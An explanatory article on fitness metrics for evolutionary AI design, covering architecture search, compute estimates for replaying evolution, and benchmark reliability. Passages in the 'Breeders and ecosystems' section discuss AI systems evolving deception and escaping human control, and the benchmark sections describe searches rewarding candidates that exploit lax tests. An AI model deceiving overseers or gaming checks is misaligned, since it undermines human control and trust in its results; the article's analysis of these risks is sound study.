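# Fitness metrics for comparing AI architectures in evolutionary design

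## What is evolutionary design of AI, and what does its fitness metric do?

Evolutionary design of AI develops AI systems with a program that generates many candidate designs, scores each one, and makes new candidates by altering those that scored well. Like biological evolution, it relies on variation within a population and selection among its members. A candidate can be the structure of a neural network, the procedure by which a network learns, or the program that surrounds an existing model and turns it into an agent. The fitness metric is the score used to select which candidates will be altered to make new ones. Engineers define it before the search begins, and the search then favors candidates that score well on it, whether or not it captures what the engineers wanted.

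The search begins with a population of designs, often random ones. A selection rule picks a parent, and the system makes a changed copy, called the child. In older systems the change is a random mutation, such as adding a layer, deleting one or swapping one operation for another. In many newer ones a large language model rewrites the parent's source code. The system trains the child if it is a network, scores it and adds it to the population. Many versions also remove another member to make room. The system then picks another parent and repeats the process. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known run that kept a population of 100 image classifiers and stopped after training and scoring 20,000.

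### Parameters, loss, accuracy and compute

A neural network is a long mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are also called weights. The architecture is the form of the formula, meaning which layers it has, what operation each performs, and how they connect. Training sets the parameters. The training program runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the right ones. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this for many thousands of batches of examples. For a language model, the loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next.

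Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a cruder measure than loss. If a network's confidence in a correct answer rises from 60% to 90%, its loss falls but its accuracy does not change. Because a network can memorise its training examples, researchers measure accuracy on examples it was not trained on. They usually set aside a validation set, which may be used for selection during the search, and a held-out test set, which plays no part in selection.

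Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic needed for training. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data, and researchers often report it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. The 20,000 classifiers occupied 450 GPUs for about seven days, or just under four GPU-hours each. That figure is low only because the networks were small and their training was short. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) report in their survey *Neural Architecture Search* that fully training every candidate has pushed some searches into thousands of GPU-days. The compute needed to score each candidate is a large part of why fitness metrics so rarely measure what designers care about.

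### What can evolve

In an architecture search, the candidates are network structures. The image-classifier run evolved two small modules, called cells, which a fixed outer plan stacks into a full network. Each mutation either reconnected one input inside a cell or replaced one operation with another from a short list. Every child trained from scratch, so it inherited its parent's design but not its learned weights.

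A search can also evolve the learning rule itself. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) represented each candidate as a program with three functions: Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer, and Learn adjusts the memory once the right answer is known. The programs started empty, and the search filled them with instructions from a list of 65 basic mathematical operations that included no ready-made machine-learning concepts. To score a program, the evaluator ran Setup, alternated Predict and Learn over the training examples, then ran Predict alone on validation examples and recorded the average loss. On simple tasks, the search found two-layer neural networks that learn by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight affects the loss.

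The third kind of candidate is an agent's program. The search edits the code around a frozen model, including the agent's tools, prompts and workflow. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents this way. The score comes from running the agent on a set of tasks.

Gradient descent works well for training weights, which it changes in small steps, but it needs quantities that can be adjusted gradually. A program either contains an instruction or lacks it. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) explains that most systems that search for algorithms with language models use an evolutionary outer loop for this reason. Some architecture searches can still use gradient descent within a fixed set of operations, by blending the operations in adjustable proportions and training the proportions.

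### From neuroevolution to language models

The earliest case that Elsken and colleagues know of dates from 1989, when Geoffrey Miller, Peter Todd and Shailesh Hegde evolved architectures with a genetic algorithm and trained the weights with backpropagation. Many later systems in this line of work, called neuroevolution, evolved the weights as well. Gradient methods train networks with millions of weights better than evolution does, and recent searches have mostly gone back to evolving only the architecture. Architecture search became mainstream in 2017, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le got competitive results with reinforcement learning, using 800 GPUs for three to four weeks. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017) applied evolution to the same problem. A year later, the 20,000-network run produced AmoebaNet-A, by its designers' account the first evolved classifier to beat hand-made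 ones on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. *AutoML-Zero* followed in 2020.

Later systems used language models to generate the mutations. According to *Agentic Architect* (2026), a system called ELM did this first, FunSearch showed that the method could produce new mathematics, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extended it to code in general. Since 2025, language models have also been writing architectures for language models. ASI-ARCH, described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ran 1,773 experiments on substitutes for the attention mechanism that need less computation. Its successor, described in *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), also worked on training data and learning algorithms. The search in *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) starts with no seed design and no hand-specified list of allowed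 parts.

With this change, the fitness metric influences which variants are created as well as which ones survive, because a language model reads the scores and random mutation does not use them. In the formal statement in *GraphIR* (2026), the search keeps an archive of pairs (Pᵢ, sᵢ), each a program and its score. It picks a parent from the archive, and the language model writes the child from a prompt that contains the parent's code and feedback from evaluation.

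### Where the metric sits in an architecture search

Elsken and colleagues divide neural architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures that the system can represent. The search strategy is the method of moving through that space, such as evolution. Performance estimation is the procedure for estimating how good a given architecture is, and the search strategy uses these estimates. The fitness metric is part of performance estimation.

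In mathematical terms the metric is a function F from candidates to numbers:

F: A → ℝ

where A is the set of possible candidates and F(a) is the score of candidate a. *Learning to reinforcement learn for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) defines performance estimation this way, as a function that evaluates an architecture on a given dataset. The notation is tidy and hides a lot. F includes the dataset, the size at which the candidate trains, the length of training, and any bonus or penalty that the engineers add. Yu and colleagues, for instance, reward a candidate for its validation result after a short training run and add a term that favours compact networks. Double the training time or drop the compactness term and the search has a different F, which may prefer different designs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture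 Search*, hold the whole training and evaluation pipeline fixed for exactly this reason: if the pipeline varied between candidates, nobody could credit a gain to the architecture. (Training also involves chance, so the same design can score differently on two runs. F(a) here means the score that the search recorded.)

### One generation by hand

*AutoML-Zero* illustrates its cycle with a population of five and a draw of three. This example uses the same sizes, with invented accuracies.

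| Candidate | Validation accuracy | In the draw? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 68% | no | leaves |
| 2 | 71% | yes | becomes the parent |
| 3 | 74% | no | stays |
| 4 | 66% | yes | stays |
| 5 | 70% | yes | stays |
| 6 (child of 2) | 72% | – | joins |

The system draws three candidates at random: 2, 4 and 5. Candidate 2 has the highest score of the three, so it becomes the parent, even though candidate 3, which was not drawn, scores higher. The system copies candidate 2, changes one operation in the copy, trains the result and records a score of 72%. It then adds the new design as candidate 6 and removes candidate 1, the oldest. Another common rule would instead remove the worst of the three drawn, candidate 4.

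The selection step in this example used only the order of the scores. It compared 71, 66 and 70 and kept the largest. It would have chosen the same parent if the evaluator had marked every candidate 20 points too low, or had replaced the five accuracies with their ranks. But if the evaluator had put candidate 5 at 72% instead of 70%, that two-point error would have made candidate 5 the parent and led to a different line of designs. Because only the order matters under such a rule, Elsken and colleagues can accept evaluations that use less compute but underestimate every architecture, provided that the ranking holds. Some rules also use the sizes of the scores. Yu and colleagues, for example, choose which lineage to extend by averaging the best rewards among a design's descendants.

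There are ten ways to draw three candidates from five. Candidate 3 wins six of these draws, candidate 2 wins three, candidate 5 wins one, and candidates 1 and 4 never win. Over many draws, the parent's accuracy therefore averages 0.6 × 74 + 0.3 × 71 + 0.1 × 70 = 72.7%. The population as a whole averages 69.8%, so selection contributes 2.9 points in one step.

Replace the scores with random numbers and the contribution vanishes. Each candidate now has the same one-in-five chance of becoming the parent, the average parent is exactly as good as the average member, and nothing keeps a good design in the population once its age runs out. What remains is mutation piled on mutation with no direction, which biologists call drift. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues describe evolution as "random search plus selection", and a meaningless score takes away the second half. A chart of the best score so far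 would still climb, because the maximum of a growing list of random numbers can only go up. (With a language model as the mutator the drift would probably be less aimless, since the model brings its own notions of good design.)

How much the metric matters depends on the search space. Researchers had filled the image-classifier run's search space with sensible parts, and random search there reached about 4% error on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, against roughly 3.5% for evolution. Even a search with a fairly bad metric could have found a decent network in that space. But in the *AutoML-Zero* space, programs that learn even a trivial task can be as rare as one in a trillion. Random search makes almost no headway there, so the search depends on the score to make progress.

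### The score and the goal

The target ability, T, is the ability that the designers want. It might be skill at recognising images in general, skill at software engineering, or something that nobody knows how to measure. The search has no access to T. It selects the candidate with the highest fitness score, F, while the designers want the one with the highest T. This mismatch is the central problem of evolutionary design.

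In the image classifier experiments, F differed from T in model size, training time and the images used, but it still picked out a design that was good by T. F was the accuracy of a small network on 5,000 withheld CIFAR-10 images after 25 passes through the training data. The designers wanted a large, accurate classifier, so they took the 20 or so best designs from each experiment, enlarged them and trained them for much longer. One of these, AmoebaNet-A, reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, then a record, with 469 million parameters. The result is encouraging, but it was not a severe test of the metric, because random search did nearly as well in the same space.

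Other searches make a similar assumption. Zhang and colleagues state that a key assumption of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that a higher score on coding benchmarks indicates better coding ability. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that the user of AlphaEvolve supplies an evaluation function that the system cannot modify, but this restriction does not ensure that the function measures what the user wants. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematical study that used the same system, states that "AlphaEvolve optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness." The meaning of a result therefore depends on the test cases, the penalty terms, the tie-breakers and the stopping rule.

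Under a rule like the one in the worked example, F only has to rank the candidates that the search compares in the same order as T; its values don't have to equal T's. But F also determines which candidates the search compares. An engineer can check a hundred ordinary designs before the search starts and find that F and T rank them similarly, but in later generations the search will mostly compare designs with unusually high F, which the check did not cover.

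## Biological evolution had no score to maximise, so why would an engineer need one?

Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone testing animals' intelligence before they bred. Biologists use "fitness" to mean roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves, which they work out afterwards. An engineer's fitness metric is applied before reproduction and determines which candidates reproduce. Evolution needs only individuals that resemble their parents, differ from one another, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those differences. Someone who wants to evolve an intelligent machine might therefore hope to do without a metric by filling a computer with programs that copy themselves imperfectly, and waiting. Without a metric F, there would be no mismatch between F and T to worry about.

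Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined an argument similar to this hope, which they call the argument from evolutionary algorithms. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence, so evolutionary processes can produce it without extraordinary luck. Computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the selection our ancestors underwent, and engineers will then be able to evolve human-level AI. Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution produced human intelligence, but they question whether evolutionary processes can do so without extraordinary luck and whether computers will soon be fast enough.

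### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom say that evaluating the candidates typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. Evaluating a candidate for intelligence plausibly requires simulating its brain while it develops, learns and thinks. They therefore estimate the computation needed to repeat evolution by counting neurons.

The estimate starts with the 10¹⁹ insects alive at any one time and generously gives each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, though most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, and a factor of ten for birds, mammals, reptiles and small crustaceans raises the total to 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, each with under 10¹¹ neurons, or less than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

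The cost of simulating one neuron depends on the detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations for each second of the neuron's life, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. Still finer models add three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while models that treat whole groups of neurons as units save two or three. Shulman and Bostrom then suppose that the computer replays a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than life. Their answer is that it would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (The lower figure looks too low. At one operation per neuron per second, the cheapest case they describe, 10²⁵ neurons running a billion times too fast need 10³⁴.)

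A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the whole replay would take between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, could do about 3 × 10²³ in a year. Outside estimates put the biggest AI training runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though AI companies seldom publish these figures. Later runs may well be larger, but one ten times that size would still fall short of the low estimate by a factor of about 60 billion.

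Shulman and Bostrom think that an engineer could avoid much of nature's waste, but they have no basis for saying how much. The saving, they write, could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Subtracting these from both ends of their range gives the following totals, in operations:

| Saving over nature | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
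| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

With the low estimate and the largest saving, a laptop could evolve human-level intelligence in a few minutes. With the high estimate and a saving of 10 orders of magnitude, no planned computer would come close. The range is too wide to establish whether the project is feasible, but it shows that feasibility depends on how much less computation an engineer needs than evolution did to identify the better candidates.

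Even these totals cover only brains. They leave out the animals' bodies and the physical world they lived in, which evolution did not have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would be a close copy of nature. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a response to a similar estimate by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, argues that the environment was at least about as complex as the brains in it. One reader replied that neither side had made its case in enough detail, which seems fair. Evolving robots in the real world would avoid the need for simulation, but it would happen in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think the important steps might then take millions of years.

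The totals also assume that simulating one planet would be enough. Any species that asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did evolve, even if that happens on only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The human case alone is therefore weak evidence that evolution reliably produces intelligence. Octopuses add a little evidence. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet they evolved memory and tool use separately, as did crows and elephants. This suggests that complex learning is not extremely unlikely to evolve, at least in animals that already have neurons. It is much weaker evidence about how hard it is to get from a crow's intelligence to a human's. Some theories of how to reason from one's own existence favour hypotheses with more observers, and on those theories the case for intelligence being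 very rare almost disappears, but philosophers haven't settled which theory is right. If luck played a large part, an engineer who copied nature would have to simulate many planets.

### What natural selection was selecting for

Much of the saving could come from selecting directly for intelligence, which natural selection favoured only incidentally. A cleverer animal may need more food and take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment it may die before it benefits from what it learns. A good deal of selection also went into contests unrelated to thinking, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. An engineer with a power supply also doesn't need to reinvent cell chemistry.

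Biologists who gave wild animals cognitive tests have not consistently found that the better performers survived or bred more successfully. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* cites a review by Madden and colleagues in which 70% of such studies found no effect. Many of the samples were small, and a hungry animal may do badly on a test for reasons unrelated to its abilities, so the studies probably missed some real effects. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association lived longer in the wild. It also collects results from breeding experiments. Fruit flies bred for better learning lived shorter lives and competed less well as larvae. Guppies bred for large brains did better on a numerical task and tended to have fewer offspring, although they survived better among predators.

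General ability is no better as a measure of fitness. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* found that problem-solving and impulse control predicted survival better than a general intelligence score did. The study covers only one species in one harsh environment, but we would expect this result if survival depends on the particular skills a habitat demands.

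As an alternative, Shulman and Bostrom suggest an artificial selection environment, quite unlike the one our ancestors lived in, that directly rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving. They cite the AI researcher Shane Legg, who in 2008 discussed the promise of determining fitness with a smooth landscape of pure intelligence tests. "Smooth" here means that a slightly better candidate gets a slightly better result, so selection can favour small improvements at every stage. The tests would start easy and get harder, and later researchers have built systems that generate such sequences of environments automatically. A good test might also need far fewer operations than simulating the candidate's whole life. An engineer could reduce computation in other ways too, such as by no longer producing mutations known to be lethal. But an environment built from intelligence tests is a fitness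 metric, and Shulman and Bostrom rely heavily on it when they argue that an engineer could use less computation than natural evolution would require.

### Survival as the criterion

Researchers in artificial life have tried evolution without such tests. In Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago, self-replicating programs competed for memory and processor time, and nobody wrote a fitness function. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises what followed. Parasites appeared that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also arose, and cheats invaded them.

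The list is remarkable for a world made of a few kinds of instruction, but every item on it concerns getting copied. Survival favours whatever yields more copies in a given world, and a program can often get more copies by doing less. The parasite did well because it had given up part of the work of its own reproduction. General problem-solving would spread in such a world only if programs kept facing varied problems and got more copies by solving them than by exploiting their neighbours.

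Avida, a later platform, kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded it for performing logic tasks. The programs became more complex, and in experiments with hosts and parasites, the conflict between them repeatedly drove the evolution of more complex functions. These results are good evidence that competition can add to what a metric achieves, but they do little to show that a search can work without one, because people chose the logic tasks and attached the rewards.

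Proposals for "naturalistic" simulations return to Tierra's approach in a richer environment. Animal-like agents with sensors and bodies would live in a virtual physical world that video-game software can run, and would have to manage their own survival and reproduction. Proponents expect these simulations to produce something closer to primitive animals than to people. Some designs also require each individual to meet a minimum standard set by the designer before it reproduces, so survival is no longer the only criterion. The standard is meant to keep the population from degenerating into programs that do nothing interesting.

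Another proposal defines intelligence as survival. The definition is attractive because, when two programs make different decisions and only one survives, the result is hard to dispute. Waiting for programs to die is slow, however, so the proposal measures how much storage space each program occupies. The assumption is that a program that occupies more space has overcome more obstacles and is therefore more intelligent. But storage space is still a fitness metric, and a bad one, because a program that fills disks with copies of itself scores well even if it can do nothing else. The proposal predicts that the programs will behave like viruses and calls for a sealed network. It also states that the system could work on a useful problem only if somebody presented the problem as an obstacle to expansion.

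### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, name these two ways of running evolution in their *PNAS* paper *Evolvable AI*. In a breeder scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The researchers warn that an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even when the evolving systems are very simple.

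Evolution happens in both scenarios, so it doesn't require a metric. In an ecosystem, however, the population adapts to whatever its surroundings happen to reward, and if that ever includes general intelligence, reaching it may take a search as large as nature's. With a metric, a breeder can choose the direction and run only the evaluations relevant to it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the system from the previous section that evolves coding agents, shows why it matters who sets the criterion. Müller and colleagues count it among the techniques that are gradually moving towards an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that humans chose the coding benchmarks that largely decide which of its agents reproduce. Boudry is right about this, even though the system also keeps an open-ended archive.

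The boundary is less clear once a model is public. Thousands of users copy and modify it and keep the versions they like. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval dog breeding, which also had many breeders and no central plan. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the distinction until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

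Müller and colleagues also see a danger in the breeder scenario. Farmers mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape. A metric made of capability benchmarks selects for cognitive ability, and they warn that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control". *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that such selection will make AI systems more able, and more likely, to deceive people. Boudry counters that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

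The chess example is weaker than it looks, because skill at chess gives a program no power over the people who run it, whereas skill at writing and running software might. It is harder to dismiss Boudry's point that selecting for ability is not the same as selecting for a wish to escape. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) raises a problem that doesn't depend on motive. Evaluators judge a complex AI system by its behaviour, much as a breeder judges an animal, so they can easily miss rare and catastrophic failures. An agent that does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks will get through a 500-task benchmark without incident about 99.5% of the time, and the search will then rank it as if it were safe. Adding a penalty for disasters to the metric would change nothing in those runs, because no disaster would have occurred.

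## What makes a benchmark usable for selection?

An engineer selecting among architectures usually compares them with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers build most benchmarks to compare a few finished models. A benchmark that does this well can still be nearly useless for an evolutionary search, which runs the same test thousands of times, on candidates that may differ by one small change, and acts on every result.

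Selection makes six demands on a benchmark:

| Requirement | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| It puts candidates in the order that the target ability would | The search improves something else |
| It separates candidates at their present level | Candidates tie or differ only by luck, and the population drifts |
| Repeated measurements agree | The search often breeds from the wrong candidate |
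| It gives credit for partial improvement | Useful first steps earn nothing and die out |
| It is cheap enough to run thousands of times | The search ends after a few generations |
| Its items are correct | Good candidates lose points, or bad ones gain them |

Agreement with the target ability matters most and is the hardest to check. An engineer can work out spread, repeatability and cost from the scores and the computing bill. The requirements also conflict. Adding questions makes a score more repeatable but more expensive, and a scoring rule fine enough to register tiny improvements may also register unwanted ones.

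### Floor and ceiling

Suppose two candidates take a multiple-choice test of 500 questions with four options each. If both are too weak to answer any of the questions, they guess and score about 25%, and the better design scores higher only about half the time. This range is the test's floor. At the ceiling, both candidates can answer everything and score 100%, so the search can't use the scores to choose between them. If the questions suit the candidates better, and their true success rates are 50% and 54%, luck still moves each score by a couple of points, but the better candidate scores higher about nine times in ten.

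Whether a test sits at its floor depends on who takes it, so a successful search will move its own candidates' scores towards the ceiling. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI, went from near its floor to near its ceiling in 14 months. In July 2025, the best model scored 6.3% and most leading models scored zero, according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025), though the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) puts the top score at launch at about 5%. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 of the 48 private problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected set, according to QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Astra also solved the one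 problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Corrections to a benchmark complicate comparisons between earlier and later scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the institute corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. Someone who solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored as little as 62% on the old version, and some of the later rise in scores probably came from the corrections. The new version has 43 problems, two of them public, so a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems.

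Even for mid-range scores, Tier 4 was too imprecise for selecting architectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Gemini 3 Pro 19%, plus or minus 6 points. That is precise enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next, but it would usually not distinguish a parent from a child that differs in one operation. Each attempt at a problem may also use up to a million tokens.

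A harder test can again leave most systems with scores at or near zero. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. The test is a good way to find out whether an AI can do new mathematics, but as a fitness metric it would rank four of the five systems equal.

### Spread and repeatability

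A test can be off the floor and still be a poor guide, if the candidates' scores lie close together or jump about. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, put numbers on both problems. They work mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where developers train small language models to decide how to build large ones. Their two quantities are:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

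noise = (standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints) / mean score

The signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models trained with similar compute. The noise is the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of a model's scores over its last checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If 25 models score between 30% and 38% on a test, and the noise for a typical model is 0.8 points, the ratio of signal to noise is about 8 / 0.8 = 10.

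Comparing checkpoints from a single run is a substitute for repeating the training, and it takes less compute. To test this, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match).

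They then tested whether the ratio predicts good decisions, using models trained on 25 datasets at sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models ranked in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs on which the order agrees, so guessing at random would score about 50%. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy and accounted for about 63% of the variation. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated with decision accuracy.

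To be usable for selection, a benchmark needs both stable scores across a model's checkpoints and enough spread between models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, scores hardly vary between checkpoints, but different models score close together. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, models spread out more, but one model's accuracy ranged over 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints.

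The models differed in training data, so the ratio may behave differently in an evolutionary search, where the candidates differ in architecture. The ratio also doesn't show whether a benchmark measures the target ability. Decision accuracy compares small and large models on the same benchmark, so a test of the wrong skill could still score well. If 25 models were equally good and their scores varied by chance along a bell curve, the best and worst would typically differ by about four standard deviations, so a ratio of 4 or less is no evidence that a test can tell 25 candidates apart.

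More questions do not always make a benchmark more useful. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, and Heineman and colleagues found that using only the best 16 improved the signal-to-noise ratio and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. They suspected that wrong answer keys lowered the ratio in some subjects. Ten of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected there by chance, so the overlap is only weak evidence for this explanation.

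Averaging a model's score over several checkpoints also raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%, but it requires running the test more often.

### Credit for partial improvement

Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer and the scorer accepts only an exact match. If errors are independent, a candidate that gets each token right half the time will produce a perfect answer about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰). A candidate with 60% accuracy per token will succeed about six times in 1,000. On a 500-question test, the weaker candidate would probably get zero or one right and the stronger one about three. The score reaches 35% at 90% accuracy per token and 60% at 95%. Steady gains in per-token accuracy therefore raise the score mostly when accuracy is already high, and a search that starts from weak candidates may never reach that level.

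In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to explain "emergent abilities", which had seemed to appear suddenly once language models passed a certain size. They argued that the choice of metric caused the jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates their argument that exact-match scores jump while the loss and the probabilities of individual tokens change smoothly.

Later experiments weaken this argument somewhat. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, with two graded measures: the probability the model gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its probabilities. Both still improved abruptly once the training loss fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition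 from different random starts and found that their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure of error. Some abilities do seem to appear suddenly, so a graded score often shows the search partial progress that a pass/fail score would hide, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Heineman and colleagues replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, which is the model's loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length. This graded score captures improvement even when a model can't yet solve a problem, because the model can still assign more probability to the correct answer. To show how much this helps with selection, the table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for models with 1 billion parameters and the decision accuracy when models with 150 million parameters are used to predict the ranking of the larger ones.

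| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

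On both mathematics tests, decisions based on the usual score were about as accurate as a coin flip. The graded measure improved decisions on 90% of the benchmarks, and the biggest gains came on tasks that small models could not do at all.

However, the paper defines decision accuracy using the same measure at both model sizes. Its figures therefore show that bits per byte in a small model predicts bits per byte in a larger one, but not how well it predicts solved problems. A candidate could assign a higher probability to the reference solution without being any better at producing a solution. An agent that edits files for an hour also has no single probability to measure, so partial credit must come from the task itself, for instance from the share of checks that the finished work passes.

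### Faulty items

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test for coding agents, gives no partial credit. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in an open-source Python project. The agent sees the report and the code, and it passes only if its change satisfies every hidden test. Three engineers had reviewed each task before the benchmark's release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on a second review of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and 59.4% had serious faults.

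The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was hidden tests that required a particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so many correct solutions crash on the first line. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not specified in the description. One task's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

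These figures imply that an excellent programmer with no prior knowledge of the tasks might score at most around 84%, because about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. The true ceiling may be lower, since OpenAI audited only the tasks that were hard for o3. The best models' scores had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of these models had prior knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on memorized release notes that named a parameter the tests required. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

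In a search over agent programs, all candidates usually share one frozen model, so whatever the model has memorised raises all their scores. This compresses the scores towards the maximum. It also favours programs whose prompts happen to elicit memorised material, which is not the skill the engineers want to select for.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

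*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit on the forum LessWrong, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's totals also include tasks with tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass, which the agents judged to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's figures fall to between 23 and 25%, closer to the LessWrong audit's range.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a pass rate of 80.3% means that the best model passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests would explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorized answers could explain others. The direction of the error matters for selection. An impossible task wastes compute and lowers the maximum score, but it affects all candidates equally. If a task accepts half-finished work, however, it rewards candidates for stopping early, and after enough generations the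 population will be full of them.

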